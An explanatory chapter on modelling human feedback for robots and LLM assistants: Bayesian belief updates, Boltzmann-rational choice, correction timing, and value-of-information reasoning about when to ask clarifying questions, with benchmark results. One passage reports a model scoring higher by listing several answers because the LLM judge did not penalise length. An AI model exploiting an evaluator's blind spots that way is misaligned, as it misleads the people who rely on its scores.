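Renoux and colleagues had already built part of this into their patrol robot, as a fixed probability that a message arrives. In simulation, losing 1% of messages made no significant difference, and results at 10% were still good on average but more variable. At 30%, the robot stopped reporting "green", the rarer colour. Their formula is cruder than it needs to be, because after any message it sets the robot's probability that the operator has the right colour to the arrival rate, no matter what came before. If 70% of messages arrive, that probability is 0.7 after one message and still 0.7 after the robot has repeated it five times.

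If a person doesn't hear a robot's message, the robot can mistake her silence for evidence that she doesn't mind. Suppose the coffee robot announces "I'm coming past your laptop" and the woman says nothing. If she hears this, she objects with probability 0.9 if she minds and stays quiet if she doesn't. A robot that assumes she heard multiplies each prior by the probability of silence, which gives 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for "minds" and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for "doesn't mind". Its belief in "minds" drops to 0.04, and its estimated value for the short route is 9.2 points.

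Suppose she has headphones on, and the probability that she heard the robot is only 0.4. A person who minds then stays silent with probability 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.64. The products of prior and likelihood are 0.192 and 0.7, so the belief in "minds" is 0.22. That makes the short route worth 5.7 points, less than the 6 for going round. With these figures, the robot needs to be at least 46% sure that she heard before it may take her silence as permission. If it isn't, it can go the long way, or roll into her line of sight and say it again.

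## Model how the person will respond

The coffee robot asks the woman whether she minds it passing her laptop, and hears "I mind". How much this should change the robot's belief depends on how often it would hear the same answer from a person who doesn't mind, either because she misheard the question or because the robot's speech recogniser missed a "don't".

Suppose answers are right 90% of the time, whichever preference she has. Bayes' rule then gives:

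| She says | Product for "minds" | Product for "doesn't mind" | New belief in "minds" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I mind" | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.79 |
| "I don't mind" | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.05 |

If the person answers "I mind", the robot stays on the long route. If they answer "I don't mind", the robot's belief that they mind falls below the 0.2 threshold, so it takes the short route.

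Now suppose answers are right only 60% of the time. "I don't mind" lowers the belief to 0.22, which is still above the threshold, so the robot goes round whatever she says and gains nothing by asking. With these payoffs, an answer can change the route only if answers are right more than about 63% of the time. But a robot that assumes answers are never wrong sets one of its probabilities to zero after a single answer, and no later evidence can raise it, even if the robot misheard.

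The same feedback can therefore be decisive or useless, depending on the response model. CommPlan, the kitchen planner, uses reply probabilities written by hand, which is manageable for a few questions. But people also point, push, grab the cup or say nothing, and nobody can guess a separate probability for each of these under every value of θ, so designers need a general rule that produces the probabilities.

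### A formula for roughly sensible choices

The usual rule assumes that a person is *noisily rational*, or *Boltzmann-rational*. She may choose any option, but better options are exponentially more likely. If she picks from a set of options C, the probability that she picks option c is

P(c | θ) = exp(β × r(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′; θ))

where r(c; θ) is the reward of c to a person with preferences θ, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably she picks the best one. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she picks the best option almost every time. A negative β describes someone who favours bad options. When there are only two, all that matters is the gap d between their rewards, and she picks the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d)).

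Suppose β = 0.22 and the robot shows both routes on a screen for her to tap one. If she minds, the long route is better by 16 points and she taps it with probability 0.97. If she doesn't mind, the short route is better by only 4 points and she taps it with probability 0.71. She is more likely to make a mistake when the routes are closer in value, so a tap on the short route is stronger evidence than a tap on the long one. A tap on the short route lowers the robot's belief that she minds from 0.3 to 0.02, because a person who minds would hardly ever tap it. A tap on the long route raises that belief only to 0.59, because people who don't mind tap it fairly often.

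The fixed 90% for spoken answers follows a different pattern, since a speech recogniser is equally error-prone whether or not a keyboard is at stake. Both kinds of error can affect the same reply, so a designer may need to model both.

β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score in the payoff table has the same effect as doubling β, so nobody can take a value that fits one set of rewards and use it with another.

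Psychologists and economists have long used this formula to model human choices. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives one justification for it. Suppose a person *satisfices*, meaning that she settles for something good enough, and her expected reward falls short of the best possible by some amount ε. Of the many probability distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so it adds no further assumptions about her. Each ε corresponds to one β, and a larger ε gives a smaller β. This is a good reason to use the formula when the designer knows nothing else about the person, but it isn't evidence that people actually choose this way.

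### What she chose and what she passed over

Jeon and colleagues' main contribution is a recipe for applying the formula to behaviour that doesn't look like a choice. The designer first specifies the options the person was choosing from. The designer then specifies a *grounding function*, which maps each option to something the robot could do, because the reward function scores robot behaviour, not words or button presses. Feedback that fits the recipe is called a *reward-rational choice*.

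Suppose the robot sets off down the short route, and the woman can either press a stop button or do nothing. The robot treats doing nothing as choosing the rest of the short route, and pressing the button as choosing to have it wait where it is with the coffee, which is worth, say, 0 points. Stopping the robot is 10 points better than letting it continue if she minds, and 10 points worse if she doesn't. With β still at 0.22, she makes the better choice with probability 0.9 in both cases. The robot's belief that she minds rises to 0.79 if she presses the button and falls to 0.05 if she doesn't, just as with the two spoken answers.

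Silence can thus be as informative as speech, provided that she knew what the robot was doing and knew she could stop it. The same recipe covers other kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | What she chose from | What her choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The routes on the screen | The route she taps |
| Demonstration | Every route she could have walked | The route she walks with the cup |
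| Correction | Every push she could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the point she pushed it to |
| Instruction | Everything she could have said | Any path that fits her words, all equally likely |
| Praise or scolding | Praise, scolding | The path the robot took (praise) or the path she expected (scolding) |

A demonstration usually rules out more values of θ than a comparison does, because the person chose her route over every other possible route instead of just one. The model of scolding includes the path she expected because studies have found that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected. For example, "Well done" may only mean that the robot did better than she expected.

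The set of options matters most for instructions. A robot can perfectly obey "Keep the coffee away from my laptop" by never bringing the coffee. But if the person had wanted no coffee, they could have said so. Because the formula compares their words with the other things they might have said, the robot can infer that they do want coffee.

Each kind of feedback can have its own β, and so can each feature of the task. The robot can combine several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that the replies are independent given θ. Two replies of "I mind" would then raise the robot's probability that the person minds from 0.3 to 0.97. But if she misunderstood the question the first time, she will probably misunderstand it again, so the second reply should count for much less.

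Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the designer may get an implicit set of options wrong. If the woman has never noticed the stop button, she didn't choose to leave it alone. They also point out that once a robot accepts several kinds of feedback, her choice of which kind to give, which they call a *meta-choice*, is also evidence of what she values. If she hits the button when she could have nudged the robot aside, she probably preferred it standing still to anything a nudge would have achieved. Their experiments on selecting feedback calculate the feedback from known reward functions, so they test the method on simulated people who behave as it assumes.

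### People who act to inform

So far, the woman has been choosing what she wants without considering what the robot will conclude. The paperclip example showed that she has a reason to consider it in an assistance game, but the optimal strategies there assumed that the two players could coordinate perfectly in advance. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) looks for a solution that people might reach without coordinating first. It draws on research into human teaching, where a teacher picks examples with the learner's beliefs in mind, and the learner interprets them knowing this. A person who chooses her actions this way is *pedagogic*, and a robot that interprets them this way is *pragmatic*.

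In their model, the person sees the robot's action a_R and then picks her own action a_H with a probability proportional to

exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

This is the Boltzmann formula with a different score. Q is the best total reward the team can expect from state s onwards if the robot currently has belief b. Since the person's action will change b, an action that clears up a misunderstanding gets a higher score, so the model doesn't need to give her a separate motive to teach.

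The robot uses this formula as its response model, which makes the definition circular. Q depends on how the robot will interpret her action, and that interpretation depends on Q. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, like value iteration, and at each step looks for a *fixed point*, where the way she chooses actions is consistent with the way the robot interprets them.

Fisac and colleagues illustrate this with a kitchen in which a person wants soup, but the robot thinks she wants salad. The salad needs chopped spinach, and the soup has none. On her second turn, she waits. A robot that interprets her as an expert acting as if the robot already knew the recipe fails to infer soup. The pragmatic robot infers soup from the same actions, because a person who wanted salad would have used that turn to add the spinach.

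They then computed how often the team would cook the right meal out of four recipes:

| Simulated person | Acts as a lone expert, ordinary robot | Teaches, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

These are large gains, but the simulated person in the right-hand column teaches in the way the robot expects. She can also infer the robot's belief from its behaviour, and any errors in her estimate are treated as part of the noise in her choices. Finally, she cannot or will not name the recipe. This restriction is unrealistic in a kitchen, but it is reasonable for preferences that people find hard to put into words.

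There may also be more than one fixed point. Suppose a person can press a blue or a red button to get a blue or a red object. The blue button can mean either object, as long as the person and the robot both expect the same meaning. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, but the model doesn't explain what makes a convention obvious.

### One round of reasoning about each other

Finding these fixed points still requires planning over beliefs, which is too slow for most robots. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies a class of games in which a much shorter calculation gives an optimal solution. It builds up the reasoning in levels:

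- H0 is a person who acts as if she were working alone.
- R1 is a robot that interprets her as H0, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does.
- H2 is a person who expects to work with R1 and takes its response into account.
- R3 is a robot that interprets her as H2.

The real robot acts as R3 and simulates the other three.

In the paper's example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will add one more each. The target is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the wide shape, but suppose the robot starts by giving it a probability of 0.2. She puts her block at the side. An H0 person who wanted the wide shape would always do this, but one who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time, since the order makes no difference to her. R1's belief in the wide shape therefore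 rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33 at most. The tall shape is still more likely under R1's belief, so R1 completes it by putting its block on top.

Starting on top wouldn't have helped her, because R1 would then have put its own block at the side. The paper calls this limit on R1's belief an *inference ceiling*. If R1's starting belief in the wide shape is below one third, nothing the person does can get that shape built, however rational R1 assumes her to be.

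H2 breaks the tie because a person who wants the tall shape does slightly better by starting on top, which leaves R1 certain of her goal. A person who wants the wide shape has to start at the side. If people are perfectly rational, R3 can therefore treat a block at the side as proof that the person wants the wide shape.

The algorithm, called Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response, works as follows:

1. Compute what H0 would do for each goal.
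2. For each action the person could take, compute R1's new belief and its response, which includes some random error.
3. For each goal, find the actions that are best for H2 given those responses.
4. Check that no action is best for two goals, and that none of these actions costs the team anything compared with a team whose robot knew the goal all along.

If both checks succeed, the game is *action-separable*, and the algorithm returns a table that links each of these actions to one goal. The paper proves that following the table is optimal for the rest of the game, in the limit where both players are perfectly rational. If either check fails, the algorithm returns no table. The algorithm's running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions.

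When people choose noisily, R3's advantage over R1 grows gradually with their rationality, β. I applied the paper's formulas to the same starting belief of 0.2, with the simulated R1's own rationality set to 1. If the person has β = 1, R3's belief in the wide shape after a block at the side is only 0.31, no better than R1's ceiling. At β = 5 it is 0.71, and R3 builds what she wants.

The paper calls a robot corrigible if the person can convey any goal to it and achieve that goal, whatever the robot believed at the start. This is narrower than the usual meaning in AI safety, where a corrigible system is one that lets people correct it or shut it down. In the block example, a single human action is enough for R3 to meet the paper's definition, but R1 doesn't meet it if it initially gives the wide shape a probability below one third.

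Some alignment researchers have objected that pragmatic robots depend too much on people really teaching. The paper replies that a pragmatic robot responds more strongly to what people do, which gives them more control even if the model of them is wrong. But that control is of little use to people who don't know they are giving a signal, as the block example shows. Suppose one person in five wants the wide shape and the others want the tall one. If they all teach, R3 builds the right shape for everyone and R1 for 80%. If they all act like H0, R1 is still right for 80% but R3 for only 60%, because half of the people who want the tall shape happen to start at the side.

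The paper reports no experiments with people, so it doesn't show which of these cases is more common. A designer who doesn't know this could treat whether the person teaches as another hidden property, as the table-carrying planner did with compliance, and let the robot learn it.

### When people step in

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) studied how people decide to correct a robot, using 3,585 corrections by 120 people. Participants supervised a robot arm as it put coloured shapes into matching holes, and they could grab the arm at any time. The robot followed preset paths, some of which ended slightly off target or at the wrong hole, but participants thought that it was learning from them and that its successes would raise their pay.

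Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether and when a person would first correct a robot, using seven features of the robot's motion. It predicted corrections better than the same kind of network trained only on the efficiency of the path, which represents the Boltzmann assumption that people correct a robot because its path is suboptimal. No feature was essential, and leaving out the distance to the goal improved most of the predictions. People apparently respond to several aspects of a movement, such as whether it heads straight for the goal, so a response model based only on the difference in reward between two paths will mispredict when they step in.

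The timing of a correction also helped to identify the hole that a person had in mind. For corrections in the first 90% of the movement, Wang and colleagues got better estimates by combining timing with where the person grabbed the arm and which way she first moved it than by using timing alone or position and direction alone. When they included later corrections, adding timing to position and direction made the estimates worse. Timing didn't improve the estimates once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very close to the right hole.

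Many participants waited until the robot had nearly finished, so a person's silence early in a task is only weak evidence that she doesn't mind. Suppose, as with the stop button, that 90% of people who mind and 10% of those who don't would stop the coffee robot at some point on the short route, but that only a tenth of these people would do it by the halfway point. Silence at halfway then has probability 0.91 if she minds and 0.99 if she doesn't, so the robot's belief that she minds falls only from 0.3 to 0.28. It doesn't fall to 0.05 until the end of the route, after the cup has passed the keyboard.

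Wang and colleagues conclude that people's decisions depend on what the robot did earlier as well as on what it is doing now. But both of their networks had access to the earlier motion, so comparing them doesn't test this. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tests it more directly. Eight people familiar with remotely controlling robots supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, and took over with a hand controller when they saw fit. The researchers separately trained a reference policy for each task to score the arm's behaviour.

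At the moments when people took over, the arm's current action was about as good as at other times. What differed was its recent progress, which had levelled off or reversed. Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a rule that predicts a takeover when progress over the last few steps falls below a threshold, and tested it on data they had held back:

| Rule for predicting takeovers | Share of real takeovers it caught | Share of its predictions that were right |
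|---|---|---|
| Recent progress is too small | 61% | 18% |
| Current action is poor | 45% | 11% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |

Even the best rule is usually wrong when it predicts a takeover, so much of people's timing remains unexplained. The importance of progress also seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that distance to the goal didn't help. The results may differ because one robot followed smooth preset paths, while the other was still learning and often got stuck. Either way, the response model needs some memory of what the robot has recently done, which has to be part of the POMDP's state, as CommPlan's timer for interruptions is.

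### How good a takeover is

When a person takes over from a robot, the robot might treat her movements as a demonstration of the right behaviour. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested how good these movements were by estimating how many steps remained to the goal after each action, and dividing by the number that would remain after the best available action. A perfect action scores 1, and worse actions score higher. Demonstrations averaged 1.91, and takeovers averaged 3.16. In 30% of takeover segments, the arm ended up further from success than when the person stepped in. The person's action was better than the robot's planned action in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

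These scores probably underrate people. They are measured against a trained policy that has its own way of doing each task, so a person who grasps an object from the left scores lower if the policy assigns a higher value to grasping from the right. Participants also had to steer an arm with a hand controller, which is harder than nudging a cup.

Still, a robot that interprets takeovers with the same β as demonstrations will learn too much from them. If a takeover favours the better option 60% of the time, it should move the coffee robot's belief from 0.3 to only 0.39, compared with 0.79 for an answer that is right 90% of the time. It seems better to model a takeover as two choices, the decision to step in and the movement that follows, each with its own β. Teegavarapu and colleagues' learning method is similarly cautious. It rewards the robot for exploring where people steered it, and only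 weakly pushes it to copy their movements.

The finding about progress also complicates modelling the decision to step in. If people mostly take over because a robot has stalled, many takeovers provide evidence about the robot's ability but little about θ. When the coffee robot hesitates beside the laptop until the woman gets up and takes the cup, she may mind the route or she may just want her coffee, so the response model has to allow for both.

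## Work out what a question is worth

A robot with a response model can predict how the woman at the desk might answer and what it would do after each answer. Before asking, it can therefore work out how much asking would improve the delivery and compare that with the penalty for interrupting her. Suppose that penalty is 1 point, on the same scale as the 6 points for the long route.

The calculation comes from decision theory, where Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set it out in 1961. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it for assistants built on *large language models* (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. It has four steps:

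1. Find the best expected reward from acting now. At a belief of 0.3, this is 6, from the long route.
2. Find the best expected reward after each possible answer. Suppose for now that her answers are always right. After "I mind", the best is 6 from the long route, and after "I don't mind", it is 10 from the short one.
3. Average these, weighting each answer by its probability. This gives 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.8.
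4. Subtract the result of step 1. The question is worth 8.8 − 6 = 2.8.

The robot should ask a question when it expects to gain more points from the answer than it loses by asking. Here it expects to gain 2.8 points and lose 1, so it asks, for an expected net gain of 1.8 points.

In symbols, V(b) is the best expected reward under belief b, and b_y is the belief after answer y:

V(b) = max over actions a of Σ b(θ) × R(a; θ)

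VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q, b) × V(b_y) − V(b)

The sum in the top line runs over the values of θ, and the one below it runs over the possible answers to question q. If the robot has several questions to choose from, it asks the one whose value minus cost is highest. It then repeats the calculation with its updated belief, and acts once no question is worth its cost.

### Answers that are sometimes wrong

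If her answers are right 90% of the time, the robot has to allow for following a wrong one.

| She says | Probability | New belief in "minds" | Best route | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I mind" | 0.34 | 0.79 | Long | 6 |
| "I don't mind" | 0.66 | 0.05 | Short | 9.09 |

The average is 0.34 × 6 + 0.66 × 9.09 = 8.04, so the question is now worth 2.04. Asking is still worthwhile, but the net gain has dropped from 1.8 to 1.04.

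More generally, if answers are right with probability a and the robot follows them, its expected reward is 1.2 + 7.6a. This has to be more than 7 to make up for the interruption, so answers must be right more than about 76% of the time. Between 63% and 76%, the answer would improve the delivery, but not by enough to justify interrupting someone. Below 63%, no answer would change the route, so the question is worth nothing.

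The value also depends on what the robot already believes. If p is the robot's belief in "minds", a perfect answer is worth 16p points when p is below 0.2 and 4(1 − p) points when it is above. This value peaks at 3.2 points when p = 0.2, where the two routes are equally good. If asking takes away 1 point, a perfect answer is worth asking for when p is between about 0.06 and 0.75.

Suppose the robot has just seen her glance at her laptop, which raised its belief to 0.72. A perfect answer is now worth 1.12, barely more than the robot loses by asking. An answer that is right 90% of the time is worth nothing, because even if she said "I don't mind", the belief would only fall to 0.22 and the robot would still go round. If she hadn't glanced, the belief would be 0.16 and the same 90% answer would be worth 1.97.

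Finally, the value of a question depends on what is at stake. If the cup had a lid, the short route would give a person who minds 4 points instead of −10. The robot would then take the short route without asking, for an expected 8.2 points, and a perfect answer would raise this to 8.8. The question would be worth 0.6 points, so the robot shouldn't ask, even though it is just as unsure about her as before.

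Dong and colleagues had an LLM assistant play two guessing games to test whether it adapts to stakes. It earned 1 point for identifying one of 100 animals and 10 points for identifying one of 15 diseases from a patient's conversation with a doctor. Across these games, a flight-booking task and an online shop, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They call it parameter-free, but somebody still has to set the penalty for each question, and the coffee example shows how much depends on that number.

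### When an answer can make things worse

For a robot that updates correctly, the value of information is never negative. Suppose the robot asks and then ignores the answer. The long route still gives 6 points and the short route still averages 4, because the woman's preferences haven't changed. Each answer moves the robot's belief up or down, but on average the belief stays where it was (0.34 × 0.79 + 0.66 × 0.05 is about 0.3). A robot that takes the better route after each answer does at least as well as one that ignores her, so it averages at least 6 points. It does better only if some answer would change its route.

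*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives the general proof. The expected reward of any one action is a straight line when plotted against the belief, and taking the best of several straight lines gives a convex curve, one that bends upwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average height of a convex curve at several points is at least its height at the average point.

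The proof needs several assumptions, and a real robot can violate all of them. One is that each answer is as likely as the robot predicts. If the robot thinks answers are right 90% of the time but only 60% are, it will follow them and average 1.2 + 7.6 × 0.6 = 5.76 points. It values the question at 2.04 points, but asking actually loses 0.24 points, plus 1 for the interruption.

Another assumption is that the question changes only the robot's information. If the coffee cools while she thinks, or the question makes her start worrying about her keyboard, the payoffs after she answers are no longer those in the table.

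The robot must also update its belief by Bayes' rule. Dong and colleagues instead show the LLM the conversation with an imagined answer added and have it estimate the probabilities again. These estimates may not average out to the original belief. Suppose the LLM lowered the belief in "minds" from 0.3 to 0.1 after either answer. The short route would then seem to be worth 8 points, and the question would seem to be worth 2, even though the robot learned nothing from either answer. A designer can check for this by comparing the average of the imagined beliefs with the original belief.

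Lastly, the robot must have the same actions available before and after the answer, and pick the best. That is easy with two routes, but an LLM that writes a new plan after each answer may miss the best one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues work out how much this can cost. Suppose the LLM writes K plans independently, each with a probability of at least 1 − δ of coming within ε of the best possible reward, and all rewards lie in a range of width D. Choosing the best of the K plans then falls short of the optimum by at most

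ε + (D − ε) × δᴷ

on average. In the coffee example, D is 20. If each plan has an 80% chance of being the best one, so that ε = 0 and δ = 0.2, the shortfall could be as much as 4 points with one plan but only 0.8 with two. Since a perfect answer is worth 2.8, the robot needs at least two plans to be sure that the answer leaves it better off.

### Preferences written as sentences

In the coffee example, θ has two values, and the designer wrote down both. But a person who asks for breakfast may care about the milk, the toast, the order of serving and much else, and nobody can list every combination in advance. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), a procedure for an LLM assistant, to handle requests like this. Among other tests, they tried it on a simulated household robot.

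They define the problem as a *conversational assistance game*, which differs from the assistance games described earlier in several ways:

- θ is a description in ordinary language.
- The state combines the state of the world with everything the two have said so far.
- Each player can send a message or act on the world. Messages include requests, questions, answers, corrections and a message that ends the conversation.
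- The players take turns, and the person starts with a request.
- The shared reward is a *goal reward*, paid only at the end, minus the costs of the messages and actions along the way. The person can set these costs, and the assistant knows them.

The game has two versions. In the first, the conversation ends after the assistant's first attempt at the task. In the second, the person decides whether to accept the attempt or correct it. Earlier work on clarifying questions generally covered only the first version.

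Standard POMDP solvers can't handle open-ended language, so REVOIR approximates a solution by looking one exchange ahead:

1. An LLM reads the conversation and writes several hypotheses about what the person wants.
2. It scores how well each one fits the conversation, from 0 to 10. REVOIR rescales the scores so that they sum to one and uses them as its belief.
3. The LLM proposes one or more actions and estimates the goal reward of each under every hypothesis. The weighted average, minus costs, is the value of acting.
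4. The LLM proposes several questions. For each, it plays a person who holds one of the hypotheses and writes that person's answer, then does the same for the others.
5. REVOIR updates its belief after each imagined answer and recalculates the value of acting. The average of these values, minus the costs of the question and the answer, is the value of asking.
6. It asks its best question if asking has the higher value, and otherwise acts.

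An LLM could supply a more conventional likelihood in step 2, since it can calculate the probability it assigns to any piece of text. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues decided against this because such probabilities often depend on irrelevant details like typos and length. Their scores avoid that problem, but they are an LLM's judgements rather than true likelihoods, so the guarantee that information can't hurt doesn't strictly apply.

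The paper also uses "value of information" for the whole expected reward after an answer, which would be 8.8 in the coffee example, not the gain of 2.8. The decision is the same, because REVOIR compares this total with the expected reward from acting without asking.

### Acting in order to be corrected

If the person can correct a failed attempt, acting is also a way to learn. REVOIR therefore adds a term to the value of acting: the expected reward from a second attempt after a correction, minus a penalty for the correction. The easier a failed attempt is to fix, the less reason the assistant has to ask beforehand. Coffee in a keyboard is hard to fix, so corrections would help the coffee robot only if they came early enough.

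Calculating this term requires the probability of a correction. In its question-answering tests, REVOIR estimates this as 1 minus the weight of its most likely hypothesis. If that weight is 0.6, the estimate is 40%, whatever answer REVOIR gives. This saves computation, but an answer that covered every interpretation would get the same 40% as one that covered only the most likely one.

### Which gold standard?

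Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on questions with more than one right answer. *CondAmbigQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects 2,000 of these, such as "When did the US leave the gold standard?" The answer could be 1933, when the government suspended domestic convertibility; 1968, when it dropped the requirement to back the currency with gold reserves; or 1971, when President Nixon ended international convertibility. For each answer, the dataset gives a *condition*, the context that makes it correct. GPT-4o, an LLM, drafted the conditions and answers from Wikipedia passages. Human annotators judged 40% of the drafts good enough without changes, and 85% after two more rounds of feedback.

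In the test, the condition represents θ. An LLM that knows the condition plays the person, and a separate LLM judge scores the assistant's final answer from 0 to 1. The usable part of this scale is narrow, because an LLM that rephrases the correct answer scores only about 0.62, while one that answers without asking anything scores between 0.50 and 0.56.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model tested. *ReAct* is a common way to run LLM assistants, in which the model writes a line of reasoning before each action and decides when to ask. With the entropy threshold, the assistant asks until its belief is concentrated enough. REIGN is a version of REVOIR that values questions by information gain instead of task reward. Both REVOIR and REIGN have word budgets, and messages are penalised only once they exceed the budget. The table uses the middle of seven budgets.

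| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions plus corrections, corrections allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.9 | 0.522 | 11.9 | 0.541 |
| REIGN | 6.9 | 0.523 | 8.1 | 0.568 |
| REVOIR | 4.4 | 0.551 | 3.5 | 0.567 |

When the person could correct it, REVOIR asked half as many questions, 2.2 instead of 4.4, and relied on 1.3 corrections to compensate. Every other method took up more of the person's time than it did without corrections. According to the paper, only REVOIR reduced its total of questions and corrections, which is true for six of the seven word budgets. With the smallest budget, its total rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

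Three of the methods have nearly identical scores in the right-hand column, so REVOIR's advantage with this model is that it interrupts people less while giving answers about as good as the others'. Without corrections, a method that generates 20 ReAct responses and takes a majority vote on whether to ask scored 0.564. This was higher than REVOIR scored at any budget, but the method processed more than three times as much text.

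REVOIR did better with larger models. With Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, it scored higher than every version of ReAct when corrections weren't allowed. REIGN and the entropy threshold came close, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR. When corrections were allowed, REVOIR scored highest among the methods that interact with the person.

### More reasoning, fewer questions

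Letting a model think for longer may not help it work out when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. Above the "low" level, the model asked very few questions, and its scores improved only slightly and unevenly. They saw similar trends with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose an answer instead of considering whether they need to know more. All three are among their makers' smaller models, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

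Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also avoided having to ask questions by answering several readings of a question at once. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from several versions of the film. It scored higher than every method that asked questions, because the judge didn't penalize long answers. Giving several answers can be sensible when a question is ambiguous, since the reader can skip what she doesn't need. But the coffee robot can't take one cup along both routes.

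Nine people helped check the simulation by reading finished conversations. They agreed with the simulated person about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. But the readers would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers that the simulated person rejected, so real users would probably make fewer corrections than the simulated person. The readers also compared pairs of final answers. When they preferred one, the LLM judge agreed in 41 of 57 cases. Because the judge disagreed with them more than a quarter of the time, a difference of 0.01 between two methods means little.

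Another check used a simulated person who sometimes brushed off questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess". REVOIR's response model didn't include such replies. When these replies made up 20% of responses and corrections weren't allowed, REVOIR still scored highest with both Llama models. With corrections, it scored within 0.004 of REIGN on the smaller model while asking about half as many questions. Higher rates were tested only on the smaller model, where the ReAct methods got visibly worse but REVOIR and REIGN did not.

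### Breakfast for sixteen people

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark closer to the coffee robot's problem. An assistant prepares breakfast in a house simulated in text, with eight possible tasks, such as making an omelette. It works for one of 16 invented people, each with about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. Five or six of these apply to a typical breakfast. An LLM plays the person and answers the assistant's questions, and small programs check afterwards which preferences the assistant satisfied. The *preference satisfaction rate* is the share of applicable preferences satisfied. If the assistant leaves out the tea, every preference about tea counts as violated.

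Patel and colleagues also trained an assistant to ask questions, using Reflection-DPO. At each step, a "teacher" LLM that could see the person's preferences chose an action. When a "student" LLM chose differently, it had to propose a question that might have led it to the teacher's choice. If the question made the teacher's action sufficiently more probable, it became a training example. The training included no penalty for asking questions.

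To run REVOIR on this benchmark, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had an LLM write 16 short statements about the person, such as "prefers butter over oil", and tracked a separate probability for each. To value a plan, the LLM predicts what the kitchen will look like afterwards and checks each statement against that prediction. The plan's expected satisfaction rate is the total probability of the statements it satisfies, divided by the total probability of the statements it either satisfies or violates.

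Suppose a plan satisfies one preference that a person has with probability 0.9 and violates another that she has with probability 0.6. The plan's expected satisfaction rate is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the robot asks about the second preference and she confirms it, the robot can change the plan to satisfy both. If she says she doesn't have it, that preference drops out of the calculation. Either way the rate rises to 1, so the question is worth 1 - 0.6 = 0.4.

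The table shows results for people whom the assistants hadn't encountered in training or in examples. All the assistants use Llama-3.1-70B.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions per breakfast |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained LLM | 34.3% | 2.3 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| STaR-GATE (trained on its own best attempts) | 33.5% | 2.0 |
| Reflection-DPO | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
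| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other people's preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Teacher (sees the preferences) | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR beat the trained assistant by 13 points while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also beat the assistant that asked before every action. Patel and colleagues found that this assistant wasted questions on things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat. Even the teacher was far from perfect because it sometimes forgot steps, such as buttering the toast.

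REVOIR reached 58.8% for people whose preference lists were among the examples, 15 points above the trained assistant's result for people it had trained on. This comparison is less fair because REVOIR's instructions already contained the list it was supposed to discover.

It is hard to say how much of REVOIR's success comes from calculating the value of questions. Another version used the same rule but kept six complete preference lists as its hypotheses instead of 16 separate statements. Without examples, it satisfied 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct. With examples, it reached 48% to 50%, but the other assistants didn't get those examples. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues don't report results for a version of REVOIR that asks no questions, so we can't separate the benefit of its questions from that of better guesses about people's breakfast preferences.

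REVOIR stopped after about two questions, although the teacher's result suggests that there was more to gain. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, so REVOIR should have kept asking as long as it estimated that another question would raise satisfaction by more than 0.05 percentage points. It must have estimated almost no gain from asking again. One possible reason is that it looks only one exchange ahead, so it can undervalue a question whose benefit comes through a later one.

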